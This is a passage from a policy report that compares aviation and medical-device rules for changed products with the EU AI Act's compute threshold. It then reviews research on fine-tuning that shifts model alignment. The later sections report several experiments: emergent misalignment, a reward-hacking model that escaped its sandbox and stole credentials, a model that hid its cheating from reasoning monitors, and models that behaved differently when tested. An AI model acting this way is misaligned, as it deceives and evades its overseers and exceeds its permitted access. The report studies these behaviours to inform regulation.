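The FAA has hardly revised the changed product rule itself. The two criteria for an automatically significant change read the same in August 2026 as in LegalFix's copy of the 2019 text. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General recommended updating the rule to deal with new technology in old designs. The FAA agreed, but the recommendation was still open in June 2026. So far the reforms have improved the FAA's information about changes more than they have altered how it classifies them.

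### What carries over to AI models

The test of assumptions is the easiest to apply to AI because it does not depend on the size of a change. Suppose a company tests an AI purchasing agent on the assumption that a person approves every order above €100, and later raises the limit to €10,000. This change uses no training compute and alters no weights, but the old test results are no longer a valid measure of the risk. Boeing made the same kind of change when it increased MCAS's authority.

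The MAX case also shows how such a test can fail. Boeing recorded important assumptions in internal documents, and the FAA received only a summary of the analysis that relied on them. A regulator can't notice that an assumption no longer holds if it never saw the assumption. The test also misses any assumption that was wrong from the start, as the four-second reaction time probably was.

Aviation's treatment of combined changes would fill a gap in the EU's one-third rule. In the earlier example, three unrelated companies each add 30 percent to a model's original training compute, and none of them becomes a provider. Under a rule like section 21.101, a regulator would consider the third company's work together with the other two companies' changes. To do that, the regulator would need a record of those changes. The FAA has such a record for aircraft because it approves modifications to them,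 but nobody keeps a comparable record for an open model that anyone can download and retrain.

JATR's point about unchanged parts also applies to AI. A developer might retrain a model to answer in Finnish while keeping an output filter that only works in English. The retraining does not alter the filter, but the filter no longer protects users who write in Finnish. A developer that assessed only what it had changed could easily miss this.

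The separate category for noise is another useful precedent because it lets a change be minor for one purpose and still create duties for another. AI rules could similarly treat a change as minor in its effect on capabilities but still require an honesty test if the change might have made the model less honest.

The changed product rule is closest in purpose to the AI Act's transitional provisions, which also determine how long an old product can avoid new requirements. But the aviation rule applies new standards to an aircraft area by area, while a high-risk AI system that loses its grace period has to meet all the requirements at once. The area-by-area approach gives manufacturers less reason to leave an old design unchanged, but it also gives them a reason to present new features as old ones, as Boeing did with MCAS.

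### Where the comparison breaks down

The aviation procedure relies on dividing a product into parts. An engineer who replaces the brakes can usually explain why the cabin windows don't need new tests, because the drawings show how the parts connect. Nobody can do this reliably with a model's weights, since the same weights may serve many tasks. If a company applied JATR's proposed default to a retrained model, it would have to treat every behaviour as affected, and more testing would be almost its only way to show otherwise.

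JATR draws a related distinction between complicated systems, where effects are roughly proportional to their causes, and complex ones, where a small cause can have a very large effect. It thought that an aircraft alone might be only complicated, but that an aircraft with its crew was complex and the usual methods of analysis might not be enough for the two together. A large neural network looks complex in this sense, since a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals.

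Aircraft engineers also work with known kinds of failure and can estimate how often they happen. If two independent sensors each fail once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. A manufacturer can therefore show that a dangerous failure is extremely rare without waiting for it to happen. An AI model's weights have no separate components whose failure rates can be multiplied in this way. A tester who can only observe the model's behaviour would need about 30 million independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 10 million.

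Even in aviation, such figures depend on their assumptions. Boeing had to show that the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure was no more than one in 10 million. Its calculation included a one-in-1,000 probability that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions, so MCAS itself had to meet a target of only about one in 10,000. JATR thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and did not belong in this calculation.

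The comparison with aircraft works better for the system around a model than for the model's weights. Filters, tool connections, spending limits and approval steps are separate parts with specified functions, and a company can often trace which of them a change affects. An AI regulator could use the aviation procedure for these parts with fairly few adjustments, as long as it added JATR's check on unchanged parts. For the weights, it could use the test of assumptions and the attention to combined changes, but not the exemption for unaffected areas.

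## How medical-device regulators treat changed products

Medical-device regulators have long experience with software, and in the United States they can approve some changes to an AI product before the manufacturer makes them. In December 2025 the official US list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,247 entries, according to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026). About 94 percent had reached the market through premarket notification, or 510(k).

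In a 510(k) submission, a manufacturer shows the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The manufacturer usually does not need to run a clinical trial. A new kind of device without a suitable predicate can go through a longer review called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

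### When a change needs a new submission

Section 807.81(a)(3) of the federal device regulations (21 CFR) requires a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The manufacturer may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it.

Good test results do not remove the duty to submit a new 510(k), because the standard is whether a change *could* have a significant effect. In its nonbinding guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), FDA tells manufacturers to assess the risks of a change first. If that assessment shows a possible significant effect, they need a new 510(k) even if every later test goes well. But an unexpected test result is a reason to reconsider a decision not to submit.

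A change to a device can require a new 510(k) whether it makes the device better or worse. A manufacturer that changes a device to significantly improve patients' outcomes will probably need one. The AI Act's test for a substantial modification is less clear on both points.

The FDA also accepts that manufacturers cannot calculate the probability of a software failure by traditional statistical methods, because software fails systematically, meaning that the same fault recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a manufacturer cannot estimate the overall probability of harm, it should judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone. This approach would suit AI models, for which the failure-rate calculations used in aviation are mostly unavailable.

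### One change through the FDA's flowchart

Suppose a company makes a monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient develops a life-threatening arrhythmia (an irregular heartbeat). It retrains the detection algorithm, and the share of real arrhythmias detected rises from 95 to 97 percent. The FDA's flowchart for software changes has four questions:

1. Is the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? No.
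2. Does it solely return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? No, because the company wanted better detection.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or does it require a new or changed safeguard against such harm? Possibly. The new algorithm may miss some arrhythmias that the old one caught, and a missed arrhythmia can kill. If the company answers yes, it needs a new 510(k) and can stop here.
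4. Could it significantly affect clinical performance that is directly tied to the intended use? Yes, because detecting arrhythmias is what the monitor is for.

The company therefore needs a new 510(k). The FDA gives almost the same example and bases its answer on the fourth question.

The function of the changed code matters much more than the amount. Replacing the company logo on every screen may alter many parts of the program, but it does not normally need a submission. A complete rewrite of the core algorithm may need one even if the company claims unchanged performance.

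If the answer to the last two questions is no, the company normally keeps a written record of its reasoning. The FDA may not see that record unless an inspector asks for it, so this system also relies on the company's judgement.

Small changes can add up, so the FDA tells manufacturers to compare each changed device with the version in their most recently cleared 510(k). If ten updates each lower the monitor's detection rate by half a percentage point, the company has to assess a drop of five points. When the combined effect passes the threshold, the company must submit a new 510(k), which should also describe relevant earlier changes that did not need one. The AI Act arguably requires the same kind of comparison for high-risk systems, though not expressly.

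### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that retrains its model every few months could need a new 510(k) each time. The median 510(k) review of an AI device took 151 days in 2024 (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*).

Section 515C, which Congress added to the US device statute in December 2022, lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. A change consistent with the plan then needs no new submission. FDA's *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024) added this exception to the agency's regulations.

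The FDA explained what it expects of AI manufacturers in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). A revised version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced it in August 2025 and keeps the same three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it plans and the performance each should achieve. According to the 2024 text, it also gives the expected frequency of updates, and specifies whether software will make them automatically and whether every copy of the device will get them.
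- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the test results that each change must achieve.
- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together.

Under the 2024 text, a plan can cover retraining on new data from the same kinds of patients, or compatibility with more scanners. It can also cover limited new inputs, such as the patient's age, or better performance for a subgroup of the patients for whom the FDA has already authorised the device. The FDA recommends that a plan include a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

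The changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA thinks they should also generally stay within the device's "indications for use" (roughly, the condition and patients it is for), because it is hard to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for a new use. The agency will consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set limits on them. It is also open to plans for changes based on generative AI, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025).

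The manufacturer must test each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. If a new version fails because of the planned change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the old version.

### Changes outside the plan

A manufacturer can depart from its plan by making a change that the plan does not include, or by making a planned change in an unplanned way. In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows. But it has to measure the results against a reference standard (the set of answers treated as correct) that differs from the one in the protocol, so the FDA would require a new submission.

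Departing from an approved plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize such devices or ask for a court order. A manufacturer will normally also need a new submission to change the plan.

In another FDA example, a patient monitor uses AI to detect the onset of physiological instability, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the false alarm rate and sensitivity are unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can claim that the monitor makes them.

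The manufacturer in this example wants to advertise the new ability. The FDA does not discuss what should happen if a manufacturer does not mention it, or never notices it because the planned tests measure only false alarms and detection. This gap may be minor for a medical monitor with one job, but a developer of a general-purpose model would face it much more often, because training can produce many abilities that nobody planned to test.

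### Fibresolve and its performance limits

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease that is hard to tell from more than 200 others. The FDA authorised it with a change plan in 2024, through the De Novo route. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, used the plan to release a second version.

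Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 combines the old neural network with a new one that also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to version 1 if some of this information is missing. The maker tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Surgical tissue supported the reference diagnosis in 94.7 percent of cases.

The plan required version 2 to meet the fixed limits set for the original device and to perform no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1, after allowing for chance.

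| Measure | Fixed limit | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of IPF patients detected) | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity (share of other patients correctly ruled out) | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, although it detected only three more IPF patients than version 1. Both intervals include zero, so the study shows that version 2 is unlikely to be much worse than version 1 but does not establish that it is better.

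In practice, the 30 percent limit required a result of about 40 percent, because the maker had to show that the result was above 30 percent by more than chance. With 83 IPF patients and the usual 5 percent significance level, that takes at least 33 detections, one fewer than version 1 had made. The 10-point margin in the comparison with version 1 would, on its own, probably have let through a new version that detected about four fewer patients. Adding the fixed limit therefore protected patients better than the comparison alone.

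Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but the more updates a maker tests on one group, the more likely one is to pass by luck. An update can also meet the overall limits and still perform poorly for some patients. Among those whose lung capacity was more than 75 percent of the predicted value, both versions detected only 11.8 percent of IPF cases.

### How many devices have plans

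Almarie and colleagues found from the FDA's public summaries that 28 of the 168 AI devices the agency authorised in 2024 (16.7 percent) had a change plan. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. The low share may partly reflect timing, since the FDA did not finish its guidance on these plans until December of that year.

There is little evidence on whether the plans work well. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) noted that little was known about how often manufacturers update AI medical devices. The Fibresolve study is unusually detailed, but it comes from the device's maker and covers only one update. It shows that a company can follow a plan, but not that patients do better as a result.

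*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, calls the plan "the standout" of the FDA's system because it sets limits on acceptable change in advance. The paper also reports that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device, so experience with plans comes from much narrower products than chatbots.

### The European rules

MDCG 2020-3, guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group of national regulators and the Commission, is the EU's closest counterpart to the FDA's flowchart. It applies to devices still certified under the laws that the 2017 Medical Device Regulation replaced. Manufacturers may keep selling these devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type, as long as they do not significantly change the design or intended purpose.

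MDCG 2020-3 has a separate flowchart for software. Changing an algorithm, adding a diagnostic feature, or replacing a user's input with an automatic control loop generally counts as a significant change. Security updates and error corrections generally do not.

Retraining the arrhythmia algorithm would therefore probably count as a significant change in the EU as well, but the consequence could be more serious. The manufacturer could no longer rely on the old certificate for the changed monitor and would have to certify it under the 2017 Regulation. The AI Act's grace period for older high-risk systems works similarly.

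For many devices already certified under the Regulation, the manufacturer instead asks its notified body (the independent organisation that assesses such devices) to approve changes that could affect safety or performance.

MDCG 2025-6, which the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board published in June 2025, explains how device law and the AI Act apply together. An AI device is generally a high-risk system under the AI Act if device law requires a notified body to assess it. The notified body checks both sets of requirements in one procedure, and the manufacturer can keep one set of technical documents.

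The AI Act's exemption for planned changes does not apply under EU device law, because the 2017 Regulation as adopted has no general equivalent of section 515C. A manufacturer whose plan satisfies the AI Act could therefore still have to ask for approval under the 2017 Regulation.

### Chains of equivalent devices

A manufacturer compares a changed device with the last cleared version of that device to decide whether it needs a new 510(k). If it does, the FDA decides whether to clear it by comparing it with a predicate, which may be another company's product. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device. Small differences can add up over a chain of such clearances, so the last device may differ greatly from the first.

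Metal-on-metal hip implants are the best-known example. DePuy's ASR XL hip reached the US market through the 510(k) route without a clinical trial. The company recalled it in August 2010, after British registry data showed that about 13 percent of patients needed another operation within five years.

In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the implant's chain of predecessors through the FDA's clearance records. They found 95 earlier devices over more than five decades, going back to early metal-on-metal hips of a kind that surgeons had largely abandoned. Such a chain can connect a new product to a discredited one, but the researchers chose a product that had already failed, so the case is not evidence of how often this happens.

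Almarie and colleagues identified the main predicate for 155 of the 159 AI devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024, and checked whether each predicate was on the FDA's list of AI devices. The 155 devices relied on 141 different predicates, 50 of which were not AI products. Half of the predicates had been on the market for less than about 2.2 years. Twenty-nine of the devices also cited additional predicates.

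Because the interval is short, a chain can lengthen quickly. If each new device could detect 2 percentage points fewer cases than its predicate and still count as equivalent, the loss could reach 10 points after five steps, or 11 years at 2.2 years a step. This is an illustration, because Almarie and colleagues did not measure whether performance declined along the chains or whether devices with non-AI predicates caused more harm.

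Section 515C prevents one kind of drift in a chain of predicates. If a predicate has a change plan, a new device must be comparable to the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Otherwise, a company could argue that its own product was safe by pointing to changes the FDA had never reviewed.

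### The case for the system

The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, recommended in 2011 that the FDA replace the 510(k) process because it was not designed to establish that a device is safe and effective. The FDA declined to do so. Defenders of the process have a reasonable case, especially for changes to existing devices.

Longer reviews delay improvements as well as mistakes. The median AI device took 372 days to get through the De Novo route in 2024, about two and a half times as long as through 510(k). If every retraining of the arrhythmia monitor needed a review of that length, hospitals would use the older algorithm, which misses more arrhythmias, for another year. Manufacturers might also stop making small, useful changes.

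A manufacturer that decides not to submit a new 510(k) must still review and document design changes under the device quality rules, and FDA inspectors can ask for the records. The FDA argues that for many software changes these requirements are enough to give reasonable assurance of safety.

AI devices also tend to have recent predicates. In 2018 the FDA reported that nearly a fifth of 510(k) clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, but predicates that old were rare for the AI devices of 2024. A recent predicate is more likely to meet current standards, although its own chain of predicates may include an old, unsuitable device.

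Manufacturers have also resisted a stricter change test. The FDA published a draft update of its guidance in 2011, but the reaction was so hostile that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Guidance for Medical Device Industry, FDA Staff on 510(k)*. The final 2017 version largely kept the 1997 approach.

On balance, the hip case is a stronger argument against clearing new products by comparing them with a predicate than against the FDA's test for changes. That test keeps the same reference version until the FDA has reviewed a new one. AI regulators could adopt this rule without adopting predicates by requiring developers to compare each update with the last version that went through a full assessment.

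### Why a general-purpose model is harder

US law treats software as a medical device only if it is intended for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. A general-purpose assistant sold without medical claims is normally outside device law, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. A device's intended purpose also determines which patients its test data should represent and which changes a plan may include, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose that could determine these things.

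Acceptable performance also depends on purpose. Fibresolve misses more than half of IPF cases, far too many for a screening test meant to rule the disease out, but it can still help a doctor who has other evidence and wants to avoid a risky biopsy. The limits of 30 and 80 percent make sense only for that use. Similarly, a general-purpose model that gets 5 percent of factual questions wrong may be acceptable for a pub quiz but not for drug doses.

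People also disagree about what the correct answer is for much of a model's behaviour. A developer could write a plan that requires each new version to refuse at least 98 percent of dangerous chemistry requests. The developer would first have to decide which requests are dangerous, and how many harmless questions from students the model may refuse to reach that rate. Fibresolve's maker faced a similar trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, but doctors could usually settle who had the disease by examining lung tissue. There is no comparable check on whether a model was too cautious or too eager to agree with a user.

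Developers often use another language model to grade answers because there are so many of them, but the grader then needs validation too. The FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for such graders, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA suggested that manufacturers could rerun benchmark tests after a modification, and asked how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises another.

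The discussion paper leaves open what evidence a manufacturer needs if it used the same grader to select a change and to evaluate it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation in that case, partly because early studies suggest that models trained on a medical scoring guide can learn to exploit it. This is possible for a medical product because clinicians can examine the product's effect on care. A developer of a general-purpose model would need a different kind of independent check for each important use, and would still miss uses it did not foresee.

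## Whether training compute tracks changes in alignment

AI regulators need a measure of change that doesn't depend on a product's purpose, and they usually use training compute. It works reasonably well for finding models that may be unusually capable, but badly for finding changes in how a model tends to behave, because very small fine-tuning jobs can change its behaviour on many subjects at once.

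### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. A developer can estimate training compute before it starts training, and a company that rents out chips can check the figure without seeing the weights or the data. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a worse model, whereas it could deliberately make a model do badly on a benchmark. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million.

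Heim and Koessler argue that more compute lowers a model's loss, that lower loss usually brings greater abilities, and that greater abilities let a model do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. Each of these links holds only roughly, so they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and would use it mainly to decide which models deserve closer testing.

A capable model can do more damage than a weak model with the same bad goals. Training compute, as a proxy for capability, therefore indicates how much misalignment would matter, but not whether a model is misaligned or whether an update has made it more so.

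Heim and Koessler also recommend leaving fine-tuning out of the count. The scaling laws that connect compute with performance describe pre-training, and the largest fine-tuning job they knew of, apart from one for a small robotics model, used only about 14 percent as much compute as pre-training. Yet they cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They would test improved versions periodically instead of recalculating compute for each one. Their defence therefore supports a threshold for new models much better than it supports the one-third rule, which measures modifications by the fine-tuning compute they recommend leaving out.

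The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", considers it the most suitable measure at present, and may take benchmarks into account later. It does not claim that compute tracks a model's tendencies. But the one-third rule is also meant to indicate a significant change in systemic risk, which includes loss of control over the AI, and that risk depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

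### Training on insecure code

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the user had not asked for. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce the effect. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when the researchers trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the conversation framed as educational. The second control is especially informative because the model still learned to write flawed code, but its answers did not look like acts against the user.

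In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers then tested how general the effect was. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, they wrote a set of correct answers, a set of obviously wrong answers and a set of subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and asked each copy 44 unrelated questions.

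Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones, and they are harder to catch by skimming the training data.

Fine-tuning can misalign a model even when only part of the dataset is harmful. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of wrong answers. With health advice, a quarter was enough to cause mild misalignment, while with code it took three quarters. All the training runs used about the same compute, so the difference in outcome came from the mix of right and wrong answers.

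The number of weights that change can also be very small. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and with the smallest possible adapter attached to a single block of a model's weights. A model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time and coherent answers 99 percent of the time.

More generally, other experiments have found that light fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

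### Why so little training can do so much

To look for an explanation inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate patterns, in this case 2.1 million. They then checked which patterns became more active after the bad fine-tuning. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona", is normally most active when the model reads speech by morally questionable characters.

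Strengthening this pattern artificially made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The researchers infer that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, some of them unpleasant. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate an unpleasant character, because such a character would give bad advice, and the model then takes on the character's other habits too.

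Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single pattern raised misalignment to as much as 62 percent. They traced the patterns back to a million web documents from an open pre-training collection and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

If this explanation is right, most of the compute behind the bad behaviour went into the original pre-training run, and the fine-tuning only had to bring out something the model already contained. That would explain why the size of the modification is such a poor guide. The steering experiments make the same point in an extreme form, since they changed the model's behaviour without training it at all. (Finding the patterns did take compute.)

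Reversing the change also takes little compute. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, about 140 in total. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5 percent. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours fell but did not return fully to their original level. A running total of compute would include both training runs as additions to the modification, although the second undid most of what the first had done.

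### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass a trait to another model through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They delete any output that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student often comes to prefer the same animal.

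A preference for wolves is harmless, but a student model might pick up a worse trait through distillation in the same way. Nobody would find the trait by reading the training data, and the public summary of training content that the AI Act requires would not reveal it either.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adapters (LoRA). They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, Qwen named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers about animals. An adapter of rank 32 (rank determines the adapter's size) raised this to 50.4 percent, while one of rank 512 raised it only to 10.3 percent. The larger adapter takes somewhat more compute to train but changed the model less. When the researchers trained all the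 model's weights instead of an adapter, the effect disappeared.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small research model with 160 million weights. They also found some weak transfer between models that shared neither starting weights nor architecture, which earlier work had suggested might be impossible. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of the students named the animal more readily than every control did, by a median of 35 percentage points. With different architectures, only 14 percent of students passed that test, and their median rise was 2.5 points.

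Both results can be true, since they come from very different models. Subliminal learning appears to be real but fragile, so it may not happen in every distillation.

A finding by Nief and colleagues that matters more for testing is that the effect of fine-tuning can depend on the model's standing instructions. They fine-tuned one student with instructions that described it as ChatGPT. It named wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers with those instructions, but in 0.9 percent with Qwen's normal ones. A tester who used the normal instructions would have concluded that the fine-tuning had done nothing, or had even made the model less likely to name wolves.

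### The share of the original compute

None of these fine-tuning jobs used close to a third of the compute that trained the original model. OpenAI has not published how much data it used for GPT-4o, so the table uses 15 trillion tokens, as in this report's running example. Alibaba reported 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. The estimates assume 500 tokens for each example of code or advice and 200 for each number sequence, with one pass through the data. They also account for the fact that training only an adapter takes less compute.

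| Modification | Training tokens | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of insecure code or bad advice | 3 million | About 1 part in 5 million |
| 140 examples that reversed the effect | 70,000 | About 1 part in 200 million |
| 10,000 number sequences, adapter only | 2 million | About 1 part in 13 million |
| Threshold under the one-third rule | 5 to 6 trillion | 1 part in 3 |

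For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, the insecure-code job would use one ten-millionth of the original training compute. These figures are rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. If the examples were twice as long and the researchers trained on them three times, the first job would still use about 1 part in 800,000. The company that ran it could repeat it more than 250,000 times before using a third of the original compute.

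### Same amount of training, different result

The amount of training does make some difference. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and its misalignment grew as training went on. When the data and scoring method stay the same, more training usually means more change.

But the direction of the change depended on what the training rewarded. In these runs, one automatic grader rewarded accurate answers and another rewarded inaccurate ones. Only training with the second made the model broadly misaligned. Some models trained with it referred to a "bad boy" persona or something similar in their written reasoning. No one could tell from a record of compute which grader had been used.

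A developer would not normally reward wrong answers on purpose, but it can do so by accident. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, for example by altering the tests that check its code. If the scoring program doesn't detect the cheating, training reinforces it.

For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus series on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key, even after describing its target as real. The version from before this training never made unauthorised attacks.

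The comparison with the earlier version shows that the training changed the model, but the change could in principle come from a large amount of reinforcement learning rather than from the cheating. An Anthropic study from November 2025 helps separate these two causes. In it, a model that learned to cheat on production coding tasks also became deceptive in other settings. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but much less of the bad behaviour spread. These instructions were only a line or two long, so they added almost nothing to the compute.

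Google reported a smaller accident in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty meant for reward hacking also reached the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning what it was doing. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces the main figures. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less common, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more common.

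If those signs are a fair measure of how often the model cheated, silent cheating became about four times as common:

1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

Judged by its written reasoning, the model would have seemed to be improving. In a comparable run where the scoring process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is a likely cause of the drop in the affected run. Google says the affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the incident is evidence about a mechanism rather than about Gemini 4 Argon.

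Models already on the market also have different tendencies that their size or release date would not predict. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested standard models on tasks that they could cheat on only by causing serious harm and evading oversight. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated on more than half of these tasks. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated on fewer than 10 percent, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Some models may have cheated less because they recognised that they were being tested.

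### Pre-training data

Pre-training uses by far the most compute for most models, so one might expect compute to track alignment best there. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pre-trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens per model, and varied only the texts about AI. Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours.

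The researchers trained one model on ordinary web data and another on the same data with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the remaining two on the ordinary data plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then had each model act as an AI assistant and choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

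| Pre-training data | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1 percent added about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1 percent added about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The four runs used almost the same compute. A model choosing at random between the two options would pick the misaligned one about half the time, so the difference between 45 and 51 percent may mean little. The fall to 9 percent is a much stronger result, particularly as it also appeared on topics that the added documents did not cover. Average performance on seven tests of general ability dropped by at most 4 percentage points, so a regulator who looked only at capabilities would hardly have noticed the change in alignment.

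Most of the benefit also appeared when the researchers added the documents only in the last stage of training, on about 50 billion tokens. Suppose another company downloaded the model after the first 500 billion tokens and ran that last stage itself. It would have used about 10 percent of the original compute, well below a third, and greatly changed how the model behaves as an assistant. (A model this small took only about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train and would not normally count as a general-purpose model under the Commission's criterion. The example is about proportions.)

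### Looking for large training runs that change little

If compute tracked alignment badly in both directions, a lot of further training should also sometimes leave a model's tendencies mostly unchanged. There is less evidence of this, and the closest example again comes from Tice and colleagues.

After pre-training, the researchers trained all four models further on the same data, with about 4 billion tokens of conversations, including 150,000 safety examples, followed by 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. This was more than a thousand times as many tokens as in the insecure-code experiment. When instructed afterwards to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pre-trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model pre-trained on ordinary data. The further training improved the second model but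 did not remove the difference that the pre-training data had made.

The documents about badly behaved AI are another partial example. They contained more than 5 billion tokens but made no difference on topics they did not cover. After the further training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary data. The researchers suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Nobody could have predicted the direction of the final result from the amount of training.

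These examples are far from an adequate test of the one-third rule. The further training used less than 1 percent of the pre-training compute. Its safety examples dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content, while the tests concerned deception and the pursuit of power, so the training may have changed tendencies that the tests did not measure. A proper test would compare a model's results on the same honesty and sabotage tests before and after another company trained it further, using more than a third of its original training compute. Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 would be a natural pair to compare.

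### How far the experiments can be trusted

Many of the measurements rest on a small number of questions. Wang and colleagues asked 44, several of which invite a malicious answer, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another language model graded the replies. A model that gives malicious answers to such questions has not necessarily become more likely to do anything harmful.

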